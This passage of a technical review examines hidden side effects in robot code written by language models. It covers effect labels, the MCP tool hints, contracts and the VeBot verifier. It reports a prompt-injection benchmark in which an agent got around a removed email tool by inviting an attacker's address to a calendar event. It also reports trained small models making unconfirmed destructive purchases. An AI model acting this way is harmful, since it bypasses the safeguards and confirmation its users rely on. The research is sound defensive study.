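A saved function may also depend on the robot it was written for. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that even minor differences between robots or rooms can make a whole skill unusable. Its system keeps a skill's purpose separate from the robot-specific code, so that a small model can edit only that code. This is useful for a function like `home()`, because a pose that clears the camera's view on one robot could block it on another.

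### How well models track effects they know about

To measure the harm from hidden side effects directly, researchers would give a model the same functions twice, once with every side effect documented and once with the side effects left out of the documentation, and compare the resulting programs. None of the studies below did this. They measure related abilities, so their evidence about hidden side effects is indirect, and some are more relevant than others.

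One such ability is keeping track of effects that the documentation does describe. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested it with five models that are now very old, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models could use eight robot skills, such as `go_to`, `pick` and `ask`. The benchmark, RoboEval, has 16 tasks in five wordings each, and each model wrote 50 programs per wording, which makes 4,000 programs per model. A simulator ran the programs from several starting situations and recorded the calls, and RoboEval checked the order of the calls as well as the answer. For instance, a robot that has to count the conference rooms without markers must visit the rooms, even if it could guess the number.

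Hu and colleagues sorted the failures into three classes:

- **Python errors**, where the code breaks a rule of the language, uses an undefined variable or never finishes.
- **Robot execution errors**, where the program asks for something that the robot cannot do at that moment.
- **Task completion errors**, where the program runs without trouble but does not do what the user wanted.

The execution errors include putting an object down with an empty hand and picking one up while already holding another, even though the prompt stated that the robot can hold only one object at a time. Invented places and objects were a larger problem for several models. They accounted for 80.5% of execution errors for StarCoder and 67.7% for PaLM 2, but only 33.7% for GPT-3.5. Hu and colleagues name mishandling held objects and asking absent people questions as another important source of GPT-3.5's errors,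 and they suggest that models have trouble tracking changing states.

The most common failed instruction was "come back". In many tasks, the robot had to go somewhere, do something, then come back and report. To return, a program has to call `get_current_location` and store the result before the first `go_to`, because `go_to` changes the robot's location. Many programs did not do this, even though that side effect is obvious. Some sent the robot to an invented destination instead, such as a kitchen the user had never mentioned. This problem did not occur when the instruction named the place, as in "return to the mail room".

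RoboEval could not have revealed a hidden side effect, though. Its simulator is symbolic: it keeps lists of rooms, objects and people instead of simulating physics. Each simulated skill changes only what its programmers specified, and the prompt described those changes. If a real robot's `is_in_room` moved the arm to clear the camera's view, the simulated version would still leave the arm where it was. RoboEval therefore provides direct evidence only about documented effects. Its results suggest that a model that fails to account for those is unlikely to handle hidden ones.

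Ying, Du and colleagues (2025), in *RoboInspector*, found ordering errors in simulated robot arms. They tested 216 combinations of task, instruction and model, using eight models and two systems for generating robot code, one of which was Code as Policies. They ran each combination 50 times and sorted the failures into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Nonsense | The output contains forbidden statements or explanatory text, so the code cannot run |
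| Disorder | The steps are in an order that cannot work |
| Infeasible | The program sends the arm to a place that it cannot reach |
| Badpose | The hand arrives at the right place at the wrong angle for the object |

Disorder is the type closest to the cup program. When the task was to throw rubbish into a bin, some programs opened the gripper before moving to the bin. The rubbish falls too early, like the cup, but here both steps are in the generated plan, in the wrong order, so a reader could find the mistake without knowing anything about the robot's software.

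Disorder was common when the instruction contained only an action and an object, such as "throw the rubbish", and much rarer when it also included the purpose. Ying and colleagues conclude that the models needed the purpose to work out which steps depend on which. This seems right, but the user in the cup example did give a purpose, and the program still failed. Its calls were in a sensible order for anyone who had read only the documentation.

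Training can also teach a model the right order. In CaP-X, a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had to stack a red cube on a green one. One of its programs moved the hand above the green cube and opened the gripper without picking up the red cube. Fu and colleagues then trained the model in simulation with rewards that depended on what happened to the cubes. On a real arm, its successes at stacking rose from 3 to 19 out of 25 attempts, close to the 21 achieved by a human expert's program. This experiment only shows that the model learned to grasp a cube before releasing it. But because the model learned from outcomes, the same method could in principle teach it about an effect that no documentation mentions.

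### Whether combined tasks fail more than their parts

Longer programs would fail more often even if their calls never interfered with each other. If each call works with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* calls all work with probability *pⁿ*, which is about 60% for *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 10. A sign of interference is a combined task whose success rate is lower than the product of its parts' success rates.

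In RoboInspector, Ying and colleagues tested grasping, moving and rotating separately and then in larger tasks, which allows a rough version of this comparison. The table uses the average success rates over eight models with VoxPoser, a system that turns generated code into three-dimensional maps for guiding the arm. The products are calculated from those averages. A short instruction contains only the object and the action, while a detailed one adds the purpose and conditions such as workspace limits.

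| Task | Actions | Short: product | Short: measured | Detailed: product | Detailed: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put rubbish in bin | Grasp, move | 50% | 50% | 70% | 69% |
| Take out light bulb | Move, rotate | 50% | 58% | 67% | 70% |
| Open wine bottle | Grasp, move, rotate | 34% | 14% | 56% | 27% |

The first two tasks did about as well as expected from their parts, or a little better, but opening the wine bottle did less than half as well as expected. Ying and colleagues trace this mainly to Badpose. The control algorithm treats the hand and the bottle as points, so the hand reaches the cap but often at an angle that doesn't work, and it can push the bottle away or damage it. If a call to move the hand also moves the bottle, and neither the program nor the documentation shows this, the bottle's movement counts as a hidden side effect. But Badpose also covers cases where the hand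 simply fails to grip the cap, so the gap in the table can't be attributed to side effects alone.

The comparison is also rough because tasks with the same actions can differ in difficulty. With short instructions, the simple movement task succeeded 73% of the time, but sliding a block to a target, which also involves only movement, succeeded 62% of the time.

The real-arm tests in *Triple-S* can be read the same way. Jia and colleagues tested three systems, including their own, on stacking objects, placing objects and doing both, with two kinds of instruction and ten attempts each. If stacking and placing had failed independently, about 25.5 of the 60 attempts at the combined task would be expected to succeed, and 24 did. A difference this small could easily be chance.

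Apart from the wine bottle, these tabletop experiments show little sign of calls interfering with each other. Such interference may be rare, but the researchers also chose functions that suited their tasks, and none of the basic actions in *Triple-S* appears to be a query that opens the gripper as a hidden side effect. A company that connects a language model to ten years of its own robot software could see a different result.

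### What examples and higher-level functions changed

CaP-X comes closer to hidden effects, because its low-level functions really have some, such as the solution that `solve_ik` stores between calls. Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition. The tasks range from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. In four of the conditions, the model writes one program and gets no second chance:

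| Condition | Functions | Perception | Usage examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | Exact positions from the simulator | No |
| S2 | High-level | Camera images, with errors | No |
| S3 | Low-level | Camera images, with errors | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | Camera images, with errors | No |

The average success rate rose at each step from S4 to S1. The step from S4 to S3 is the most relevant here because it changes only the documentation. Fu and colleagues added the examples because the open-source models often wrote code that did not run, and almost every model did better with them.

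The examples do not mention the stored solution in `solve_ik`, so the improvement cannot come from disclosing it. They may help with the misleading docstring of `plan_grasp`. The example there converts a grasp to room coordinates and applies no offset, so a model that copied it would avoid shifting the grasp twice, even without identifying the problem. It is unknown how much of the gain comes from this.

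Fu and colleagues point out that programs stopping with a Python error explain only part of the drop from S1 to S4, so other programs must have run to the end and still failed. Failures caused by a hidden side effect would be in this second group, along with those caused by bad grasps, wrong coordinates and poor plans. The published success rates do not separate these causes. One could easily measure the effect of the stored solution by clearing it before every call, rerunning the same programs and comparing the results, but Fu and colleagues do not report such a test.

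Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, also wrote programs with the same functions and reached an average success rate of 88.5%. None of the 12 models matched this in a single attempt at S4. But the researchers could run their programs and fix them until they worked. If an undocumented effect spoiled a run, they could see the robot do something odd and change the code, even if they never found out why. The models in S1 to S4 could not do this, so the comparison reflects both programming skill and the chance to observe the robot.

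Models generally did better when they could run code, read the output and revise. Sending the raw camera image back after each turn gave worse results than sending only the program's printed output. The best results came when a separate vision model described in words what had changed since the previous image. In the cup example, that description could mention that the cup is on the floor, which can't be learned from the return value or the controller.

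CaP-Agent0 builds on these findings, and a version that combined three models averaged about 68% over the seven tasks. It stacked cubes in 98% of trials, passed an object between two arms in 20%, and never inserted a peg. One of its problems was misjudging whether a task was complete. An agent told to check more carefully still needs a check that can distinguish success from failure. When Fu and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged more verification and debugging, the average was about 65%, so the prompt did not help.

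### Whether models can discover effects by trying a function

An agent could run a function to find out what its documentation leaves out. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tested how well models do this with 741 ordinary Python functions. The model saw a function with a meaningless name and two examples of inputs and outputs, but no code. It could try more inputs, up to a limit, and then had to describe what the function does. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A coding model also rebuilt the function from the description, and the researchers compared the rebuilt function's outputs with those of the original.

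The best model, Claude-4-Opus, scored 2 or lower on over 45% of the functions. For most models, being able to try inputs made no significant difference compared with seeing only the two examples. It helped the stronger models slightly.

Ashok and colleagues had a language model classify every failure of the three strongest models. Insufficient exploration accounted for 48.7% of failures. In these cases, the model tried ordinary inputs, got results that fitted its guess, and stopped before trying an input that would have disproved it. Another 43.3% were reasoning errors, in which the final description contradicted results the model had already received. For example, one function returned true only if a capital letter followed a lower-case one. Claude-4-Opus was given the result that "ABC" returned false, but still concluded that the function checks for at least one capital letter.

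All the functions in the study are stateless, so their output depends only on the input and one call does not affect the next. The result is therefore not direct evidence about side effects, which should be harder to find. In the earlier notation, a stateless function maps *a* to *r*, so a tester needs to vary only the arguments and check only the return value. For a robot call, the tester also has to vary the starting state *s* and check the new state *s′*. An agent could call `find_free_spot` on the table, the counter and a shelf, get a correct position every time, and conclude that it understood the function. It would discover that the call also opens the gripper only if it tried the call while holding something or checked the gripper afterwards.

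Ashok and colleagues trained small models with rewards from a critic that had the correct description and penalized them for stopping too early. The trained models tried more inputs and understood the functions somewhat better, and one with eight billion parameters matched GPT-5-mini. Newer models than those in the study may explore more thoroughly without such training.

On a robot, however, each trial can have physical consequences. After a wrong guess about a text function, an agent only needs to make another query. If it tests `find_free_spot` while the robot is holding a cup, it will learn that the function opens the gripper, but the robot will also drop the cup.

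## Classifying calls by what they change

An agent that learns what `find_free_spot` does by trying it may break a cup. An engineer who knows the code can prevent this by declaring what each call changes before anyone runs it. An *effect label* reduces that declaration to a category, such as read-only, correctable or irreversible. The categories are coarse, but other software can use them without analyzing the function's code, for example to prompt a person for approval before an irreversible call or to block a repeat of one.

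Nobody seems to have tested effect labels on robot programs written by a language model. The studies below labelled calls that send emails, edit files and buy things, so their results only partly apply to robots.

### Labels from compilers

Compilers use information about effects to decide which parts of a program they may move or delete. In a type-and-effect system, which Lucassen and Gifford described in 1988, an expression has a type, such as "number", and a list of the regions of memory it reads and writes. If an expression neither reads nor writes memory, the compiler can compute it once and reuse the result. If two expressions write to the same region, the compiler must keep them in order.

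Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, applied this idea to the tools of language-model agents. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office where an agent schedules meetings, answers emails and keeps a task list. Each of its 18 tools has one of four labels, and each label comes with a rule for the agent:

| Label | What the call does | Example | Rule for the agent |
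|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Skip it if the value is already known |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | Find events | Do not repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | Changes the state in a way that the agent can correct later | Move an event | First read the state that it changes |
| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

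"Write" and "destructive" calls differ in their consequences. Sending an email technically only adds a message to a mailbox, but Kovalenko and Redchych call it destructive because the recipients will have read it.

Each tool also has a flag for whether it is *idempotent*, meaning that running it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as running it once. The flag is independent of the label. Cancelling an order is destructive but idempotent, while creating a meeting is an ordinary write that adds a second meeting if the agent repeats it. Among robot calls, `goto("counter")` should be idempotent, but the AgiBot's `go_forward` moves the robot another metre every time, so an agent that repeats it because the first reply got lost could drive the robot into the table.

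The last declaration is a *footprint*, the list of resources that a call reads and writes. The footprint of `update_event` contains the one event named in its arguments, and the footprint of `find_events` contains all events. If an argument is still unknown, the footprint covers every resource of the kind that argument names. Footprints supply the sets *R*(*f*) and *W*(*f*) from the previous section, so software can use them to find pairs of calls whose order might matter.

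### Other labelling schemes

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard through which servers offer tools to language models. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the protocol's four yes-or-no "hints", which indicate whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is idempotent, and whether it interacts with an open world of outside parties. A tool without hints is assumed to be the worst case on all four. The software that connects the model to the tools might run a read-only tool immediately but ask the user before running a destructive one.

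The word "hint" is deliberate, because a server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The standard therefore requires clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to enforce it by other means, such as network controls.

Model Context Protocol's distinction between destructive and additive changes also fits robots poorly, though it works for files and databases. Moving an arm replaces one pose with another rather than adding anything, so two careful engineers could reasonably give `home()` different hints.

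*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the honesty of a tool's author. It is a system for running agents in which a tool can reach files, networks and other programs only through a fixed set of operations. The designers sorted these operations into classes and rated how well the system can undo each one. From best to worst, the ratings are read-only, reversible, agent-reversible and irreversible. "Agent-reversible" means that the system can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the change.

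A tool gets the worst rating among the classes it uses. L3M computes this rating from the code, and the tool's author can only make it stricter. The rating determines whether a second model reviews a call before it runs. However, tools whose reach a person has limited in advance, such as to a list of approved websites, run without review even if their effects are permanent. Eisenach and colleagues say this exception shows where review takes place, not that the call is harmless. For example, a robot arm confined to the space above a table could still break everything on it.

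L3M also has proofs for some of its ratings. For a file edit, the proof shows that undoing the edit restores the old contents, assuming the storage returns what it saved. A similar proof is hard to imagine for a robot's motion, because moving the arm back does not put back objects it knocked over.

Some systems save time by guessing an agent's next call and running it before the model has finished writing it. For these systems, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, flag each tool as safe or unsafe to run early. They point out that idempotence is the wrong test, because deleting a file twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but the file is still gone if the guess was wrong.

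Song and colleagues compared three policies in a simulation with 14 unsafe and 7 safe tools. When the system ran every guess, it made an average of 124 wrong irreversible calls in a stream of 400. When it ran unsafe tools only if the request closely resembled an earlier one, it still made 40, because a wrong guess can look almost identical to a right one. With the flag, it made none by design, since it never runs an unsafe tool early, but about 41 correct guesses per stream had to wait.

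The result also assumes that every flag is correct. An engineer who relied on the documentation would flag `find_free_spot` as safe. The system might then run it, guessing that the program would include it, and the robot could drop a cup even though the finished program did not contain the call.

| Scheme | Who or what sets the label | What the label is for |
|---|---|---|
| EffectWorld | The tool's designer | Checking recorded runs and producing training data |
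| MCP hints | The server's author | Mostly deciding whether to ask the user |
| L3M ratings | L3M, from the operations that the tool uses | Deciding whether a second model reviews the call |
| SPECMEM flag | The tool's designer | Deciding whether the call may run on a guess |

### Labelling a call that calls others

For the example robot, L3M's approach of computing labels from code works better than asking each author. Write direct(*f*) for the effects that a function *f* has through its own lines, and let *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ be the functions it calls. Then

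effects(*f*) = direct(*f*) ∪ effects(*g*₁) ∪ … ∪ effects(*g*ₖ).

A function has its own effects plus all the effects of everything it calls. The calculation starts with the functions that call nothing else and works up to their callers. If functions call each other in a circle, it can start with an empty set of effects for each one and repeat until no set grows.

| Function | Direct effects | Effects from the functions it calls |
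|---|---|---|
| `largest_gap` | None | None |
| `camera.capture` | Reads the camera | None |
| `arm.move_to` | Changes the arm's pose | None |
| `gripper.open` | Changes the gripper and any object in it | None |
| `home` | None | Changes the arm's pose, the gripper and any object in it |
| `find_free_spot` | None | Reads the camera; changes the arm's pose, the gripper and any object in it |

All of the effects of `find_free_spot` come from the functions it calls, which may be why its author did not think to document them. Its documentation suggests the label "read", but it should be labeled "destructive", like `gripper.open`. `gripper.open` has that label because the robot may be unable to undo the release of an object.

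The footprints now tell a reviewer where to look for the problem in the cup program. `pick` and `find_free_spot` both change the gripper and the object in it, so their order may matter.

This calculation is cautious, so the set includes the gripper even if a function opens it only in a branch that rarely runs, or opens it and then closes it again. Including the second case is useful here because the robot would drop the cup when the gripper opened, and closing the gripper would not undo that.

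The calculation needs the source code, but in robot software a function's source often doesn't show its effects. A Python function may send a message to another process or call the manufacturer's compiled library, and the effects occur there. Someone then has to label that function by hand. The formula only passes the label on to the functions that call it, so a wrong label affects every function that calls the mislabelled one, directly or indirectly.

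A correct label also has to reach the person or program that acts on it. Suppose the robot asks the user to confirm every destructive call. If the message is "Find a free spot on the table?", the user will say yes and the cup will fall. The message would have to mention that the gripper will open while holding the cup. Model Context Protocol reported in March 2026 that no MCP client showed the hints in its approval messages.

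### When the label depends on the state

The cup program and its repaired version also get the same label. Both contain the same functions, so the formula assigns them the same effects. They differ only in what the gripper is holding when it opens.

Whether a robot can reverse a call often depends on the state in which the call runs. `gripper.open()` has at least three different outcomes:

| State before the call | What opening the gripper does | Can the robot restore the earlier state? |
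|---|---|---|
| The gripper is empty | Moves the fingers | Yes, by closing them |
| The gripper holds a cup that stands on the table | Releases the cup where it stands | Probably, by grasping it again |
| The gripper holds a cup a metre above the floor | Drops the cup | Not if the cup breaks |

The label is therefore a function of the call, its arguments and the state, which one can write as ℓ(*f*, *a*, *s*). If each function may have only one label, the safe choice is the worst value over all arguments and states:

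label(*f*) = max ℓ(*f*, *a*, *s*), over all *a* and *s*.

This classifies `gripper.open`, `home`, `find_free_spot` and `place` as destructive. The robot would then ask for permission to open an empty gripper every time it starts up, and to put down a cup the user has just asked it to put down. Users who see many pointless requests will probably stop reading them.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, offers a partial alternative. The study grades what an agent did when an attacker hid instructions in its emails or files, on a scale from L0 to L6:

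| Level | Worst outcome in the run |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | The agent tried a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible change that affects only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible change that affects only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| L5 | New access or privileges for someone |
| L6 | A chain of harmful actions that become more severe |

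Some tools do not have a fixed level. Sending an email can be L3 or L4, depending on the address in the arguments. Cancelling a calendar event can also be L3 or L4, but its arguments contain only the event's identifier, so the grading program looks up the event and checks who was invited. Similarly, a robot could check what it is holding before it labels `home()`.

However, Owiredu-Ashley looks up only who an action affects. A fixed table lists whether each tool is reversible. Appending text to a file counts as irreversible because the test system keeps no earlier versions. It would be reversible in a system that did, so the table has to be rebuilt for each new environment. A robot's environment can change within a single program, for instance when the arm moves from a tabletop to a stone floor.

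A label that depends on the state can also be wrong if the robot's record of that state is wrong. In the cup program, the controller still records a held cup after the cup has fallen. This is the safer error, because it would make the robot too careful. But if a program sets the record to "empty" while the cup is still in the gripper, the robot would label opening the gripper as harmless. Measuring the distance between the fingers would provide a useful second source.

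Reading is harder to separate from changing on a robot than in an office program. A calendar query leaves the calendar unchanged, but a robot may have to move its arm or drive to another room to see what it needs. None of the four EffectWorld labels describes a call that reads the state of the table and changes the pose of the arm, so such a call has to count as a write. This works reasonably well for `find_free_spot`, because the rule for a write is to check the state it will change before making the call, and an agent that checked the gripper would find a cup in it.

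The rule could become circular, though. If looking at the table is itself a write, the agent has to look at something else first, and so on. Robots avoid this with sensors that need no motion, such as those that measure joint angles and gripper width.

Other rules from EffectWorld would need to change too. Its agents should not repeat a read unless a write came in between, because only writes change the simulated office. In a kitchen, a person may take the free spot on the table while the robot is driving, so it makes sense for the robot to look again. Kovalenko and Redchych also use software that removes reads whose results the agent never uses. On a Tello drone, such software might remove the height reading that was keeping the drone in the air.

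### Whether labels improve what agents do

In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) tested how much a tool's interface matters. Each comparison in Wang's test framework, AFT-Bench, varied only the interface and kept the task, the software behind the tools, the injected failure and the language model the same. The main experiments used models from three families on six kinds of task.

In one kind of failure, a request reaches the server and takes effect, but the reply gets lost. If *O*(*s*) is what the agent observes in state *s*, then

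*O*(*s*<sub>commit</sub>) = *O*(*s*<sub>no-commit</sub>).

The agent sees a timeout whether or not the request took effect, but it should try again only if the request did not. A better model can guess more accurately, but it cannot be certain, because the information is missing. Wang describes how the interface can solve this, either by providing evidence of what happened or by making one action safe in both cases, for example by ensuring that a repeated request has no further effect.

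Interfaces that handled effects explicitly reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50 points, though the size of these reductions varied between models. The results don't show that labels alone would have achieved this, because the interfaces could also make a retry harmless or reject a change based on outdated data. These protections work even if the model ignores every label.

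The same reasoning applies to robots. If the reply to `go_forward` gets lost, the robot may be at its old position or a metre further on, and an agent with no other information can't know which. A call that names a destination, such as `goto("table")`, is safe to repeat in both cases if the route is still clear. The cup program has a related problem at the end, because the controller's state and the return value are the same whether the cup is on the table or on the floor. A label on `find_free_spot` could help the model avoid dropping the cup, but it wouldn't help the agent notice that the cup had fallen.

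In Wang's tests, interfaces that verified the result after a call reduced false claims of success by 27.8 points. How much verification helped depended strongly on the model.

Kovalenko and Redchych tested whether models can learn the rules that go with the labels by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct runs. Before this training, the model made 94 destructive calls without asking the user in 498 office tasks, even though it had been instructed to ask. Training raised its success rate from 53% to 99%, and one of the trained versions made no destructive calls without asking.

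They then gave the models a simulated online shop, with 17 tools that had not appeared in the training. The results were mixed:

| In the online shop (547 tasks) | Untrained | Trained on office tasks | Trained with labels in the tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74% | 83% | 84% |
| Destructive calls without confirmation | 7 | 24 | 19 |

Training made the model more successful in the shop but also less careful. When users asked it to buy something, the trained versions often paid without checking first. Sometimes the user objected to the wording of the answer and the model paid again. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, such as the one that deletes an event, but not before irreversible actions in general.

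A likely reason is that the model was not given the labels. EffectWorld used them to check runs and choose training examples, but the model received only names, descriptions and arguments. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore trained another version with the labels in the tool descriptions. They also renamed the office tools in a third of the simulated office examples so that the model could not rely on names. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%, but unconfirmed destructive calls fell only from 24 to 19, which could be due to chance.

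Three other small models showed the same pattern. They made 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop before training, and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Some of this increase probably came from the trained models doing more, since the untrained versions completed at most 14% of the tasks. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen3-4B, which completed 74% before training.

These experiments give only limited guidance for robots. All the models had at most four billion parameters, and the robot programs described earlier mostly came from much larger ones. The study also didn't test giving the labels to an untrained model, which is probably what a robotics company would try first. The failure to transfer is still a reason for caution, because robot APIs use many names for the same action. A model that had learned to check the gripper before calling `open_gripper` might not check it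 before calling `home`.

### Wrong, outdated and coarse labels

The simplest failure is a wrong label. An engineer who writes labels from the documentation will repeat its omissions and label `find_free_spot` "read-only". This may be worse than no label. Under MCP's cautious defaults, software would treat an unlabelled `find_free_spot` as destructive, whereas the wrong label could switch off the request for confirmation.

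A label can also be correct but describe something other than what the reader assumes. For example, the `const` on Franka Robotics' `homing()` covers only the program's memory, not the robot's physical state.

A language model could help write labels, but the evidence comes from an easier problem. Owiredu-Ashley asked three models to grade 188 recorded runs on the severity scale, and their grades matched the grading program's exactly in 86% to 97% of runs. The records contained tool names such as `delete_file`, which make the effect obvious. A record that `find_free_spot` succeeded gives no sign of what the call changed. All three models also missed every chain of escalating actions and graded only the worst single step.

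Labels can become outdated when the software changes. A "read-only" label on Spot's diagnostic routine, for example, would have become false with the release that added the gripper movement. Such changes can be hard to notice. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry, and none contained the tools' definitions, so comparing two versions in the registry would not show a developer whether a tool had changed.

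Even accurate labels may give too little detail. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted the hints on 98,291 MCP tools and found that hints are common but describe each call only roughly. The hints cannot fully express any of the capabilities software would need to rule out the failures in the study, such as a reliable way to check whether a call took effect.

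Trofimov and Novikov argue that no single scale from reversible to irreversible is enough. They distinguish five properties: whether a call is idempotent, whether it is reversible, when its effect becomes externally visible, whether it always does the same thing, and whether it can swap order with other calls without changing the result. A call can have one of these properties without another. For example, two calls that each raise an arm by a fixed amount can run in either order, but repeating one raises the arm further. `goto("counter")` and `goto("table")` are each safe to repeat, but their order determines where the robot ends up.

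Some failures also result from a combination of calls, so a label on one call cannot describe them. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a flight for €900 and a hotel for €700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight it cannot return. Similarly, the label on `find_free_spot` can show that the call opens the gripper, but it does not include the precondition that the gripper must be empty.

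### Tools that can do almost anything

Labels are least informative for general-purpose tools. A shell, for example, runs whatever command the agent types, so its label has to cover every possible command. L3M gives its shell the worst rating and reviews each use by default. The reviewer can suggest a narrower tool that does the same work, such as a file-search tool that needs no review when the agent wants to search files.

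Code-as-policy has this problem from the start. If the robot's software offers the model a single tool that runs a Python program, that tool must count as destructive, and its label does not distinguish a program that reads a sensor from one that throws a cup. Labels are more useful on the functions inside the program. The formula above can then combine those labels, as long as the program can reach the robot only through those functions.

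That condition matters because an agent may find another way to cause the same effect. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, a defence removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending emails. The benchmark's own measure of successful attacks fell from 40% to zero, but in one of the 55 runs with the defence, the agent still contacted the attacker by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. A robot could have a similar gap if its software guarded `gripper.open` but let programs set the position of the fingers directly.

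An ordinary arm motion is a general-purpose tool in this sense. `arm.move_to` can be labeled as changing the arm's pose, but the arm may also push a cup off the table, close a drawer or hit a person, depending on the target and what lies in between. A complete footprint would have to include everything within reach. Nearly every motion would then conflict with every other call that involves an object, and the labels would no longer help find the few pairs that matter. Software could narrow the footprint by calculating which objects the arm will pass close to, but this requires a reliable model of the room.

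## Checking a program against declared preconditions and effects

A *contract* declares what must be true before a call and what the call changes, in a form that software can check. A checker can use contracts to work out what the robot is holding at each line, so it can distinguish the cup program from its repaired version, which it cannot do with effect labels.

### Contracts for the cup program

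The contracts below describe the state as a set of facts:

| Call | Requires | Adds | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `goto(x)` | Nothing | `at(x)` | The previous location |
| `pick("cup")` | `at(counter)`, `hand_empty` | `holding(cup)` | `hand_empty` |
| `find_free_spot("table")` | `at(table)` | `hand_empty` | `holding(cup)` |
| `place(spot)` | `at(table)`, `holding(cup)` | `hand_empty`, `on(cup, table)` | `holding(cup)` |

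Let *S* be the set of facts before a call *f*. The checker first tests whether *S* contains everything that *f* requires. If it does, the facts after the call are

*S′* = (*S* − removes(*f*)) ∪ adds(*f*).

Planning software has used this rule since STRIPS, a planner from the early 1970s. For the cup program, which starts with an empty hand, it gives:

| Line | Required facts | Facts after the line |
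|---|---|---|
| `goto("counter")` | None | `at(counter)`, `hand_empty` |
| `pick("cup")` | Present | `at(counter)`, `holding(cup)` |
| `goto("table")` | None | `at(table)`, `holding(cup)` |
| `find_free_spot("table")` | Present | `at(table)`, `hand_empty` |
| `place(spot)` | `holding(cup)` is missing | The check fails |

The robot has not moved yet, so the cup is still on the counter. The repaired program passes because it searches for a free spot before picking up the cup.

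The check fails at `place`, although the robot would drop the cup one line earlier, during `find_free_spot`. If the program ended after that call, the check would pass and the robot would still drop the cup. A better contract for `find_free_spot` would therefore also require `hand_empty`.

When a program branches, the checker follows each path and keeps only the facts that hold on all of them. In the earlier loop that moved several cups, one path to `place` calls `find_free_spot` and the other skips it. The checker can't prove that the hand still holds a cup when the program reaches `place`, so it rejects the program.

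The result depends on the entry for `find_free_spot`. Suppose an engineer writes that entry from the one-line documentation, which mentions only a return value. The contract then adds and removes no facts, `holding(cup)` is still in the set at the last line, and the check passes. As designed, the checker leaves every unmentioned fact unchanged, so omitting the gripper from a contract is equivalent to declaring that the call doesn't touch it.

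### VeBot: checking before and during the run

Some preconditions depend on facts unknown before the program starts, such as whether a chair is blocking the doorway. VeBot, the system presented in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), therefore checks the whole program once before it runs, then checks it again piece by piece as the robot learns about its surroundings.

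For VeBot, the language model writes in a small robot control language instead of Python. The language has instructions such as `forward 3`, `goto 1,4,90` and `grasp "cup"`, plus conditionals and loops. Contracts are practical here because the list of instructions is short enough for engineers to attach conditions to every one.

A compiler first checks that the symbols are valid and that each instruction has the right form. Its semantic checks then require that variables have values before use, arguments are in range, and prerequisite instructions come first. For example, `goto` is valid only after `slam`, which starts simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), the process that builds a map and estimates the robot's position on it. As a typical failure, Nie and colleagues give a Python program in which the robot tries to navigate before SLAM is ready. This dependence on the controller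 state isn't visible in the name `goto`, but the compiler can enforce it without knowing anything about the room. Because the compiler checks only the order, the rule also relies on `slam` not finishing until the robot knows where it is.

If the compiler finds errors, it sends the model the line numbers, the faulty code and the causes. It keeps checking after the first error so the model can fix several at once. A program that passes becomes a control flow graph, in which each node is a run of consecutive instructions and each arrow shows where execution may go next.

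The second check works through this graph:

1. The verifier takes the next instruction and compares its preconditions with the current data, which include the map, the detected objects, and the state of the robot and its gripper. `forward 3` needs enough free space ahead, and `grasp` needs an object within reach.
2. If the instruction passes, the verifier adds it to a list and updates the data with the effects it expects. The robot has not moved yet.
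3. The verifier continues until an instruction fails or depends on missing information.
4. The robot executes the verified instructions. The verifier then updates its data from the sensors and continues from where it stopped.

Step 3 depends on the problem. If an instruction would cause a collision, the model has to rewrite that part. If the destination is in an unmapped area, the robot drives to the nearest reachable point on the map and looks from there. If an `if` statement depends on an object list that doesn't exist yet, the robot runs the verified part first to obtain the list.

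Step 2 relies only on declared effects, but in step 4 the sensors may reveal others. A VeBot-style check of the cup program would have to pause before `place(spot)`, because `spot` has no value until `find_free_spot` has run. The sensors would then show an open gripper. If the contract for `place` required a closed gripper, the verifier would stop the program and prevent the false report of success, but the cup would already be on the floor. The runtime preconditions that Nie and colleagues describe cover collisions and grasping, so someone would have to add the closed-gripper requirement.

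In simulation, VeBot succeeded on over 88% of 35 household tasks with each of five language models. None of three Python-based systems reached 60% with any model. Nie and colleagues also ran 15 tasks on a small wheeled robot with an arm, and the table shows how many succeeded:

| Model | Code as Policies | With Python errors returned | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
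| Qwen-14B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen-32B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
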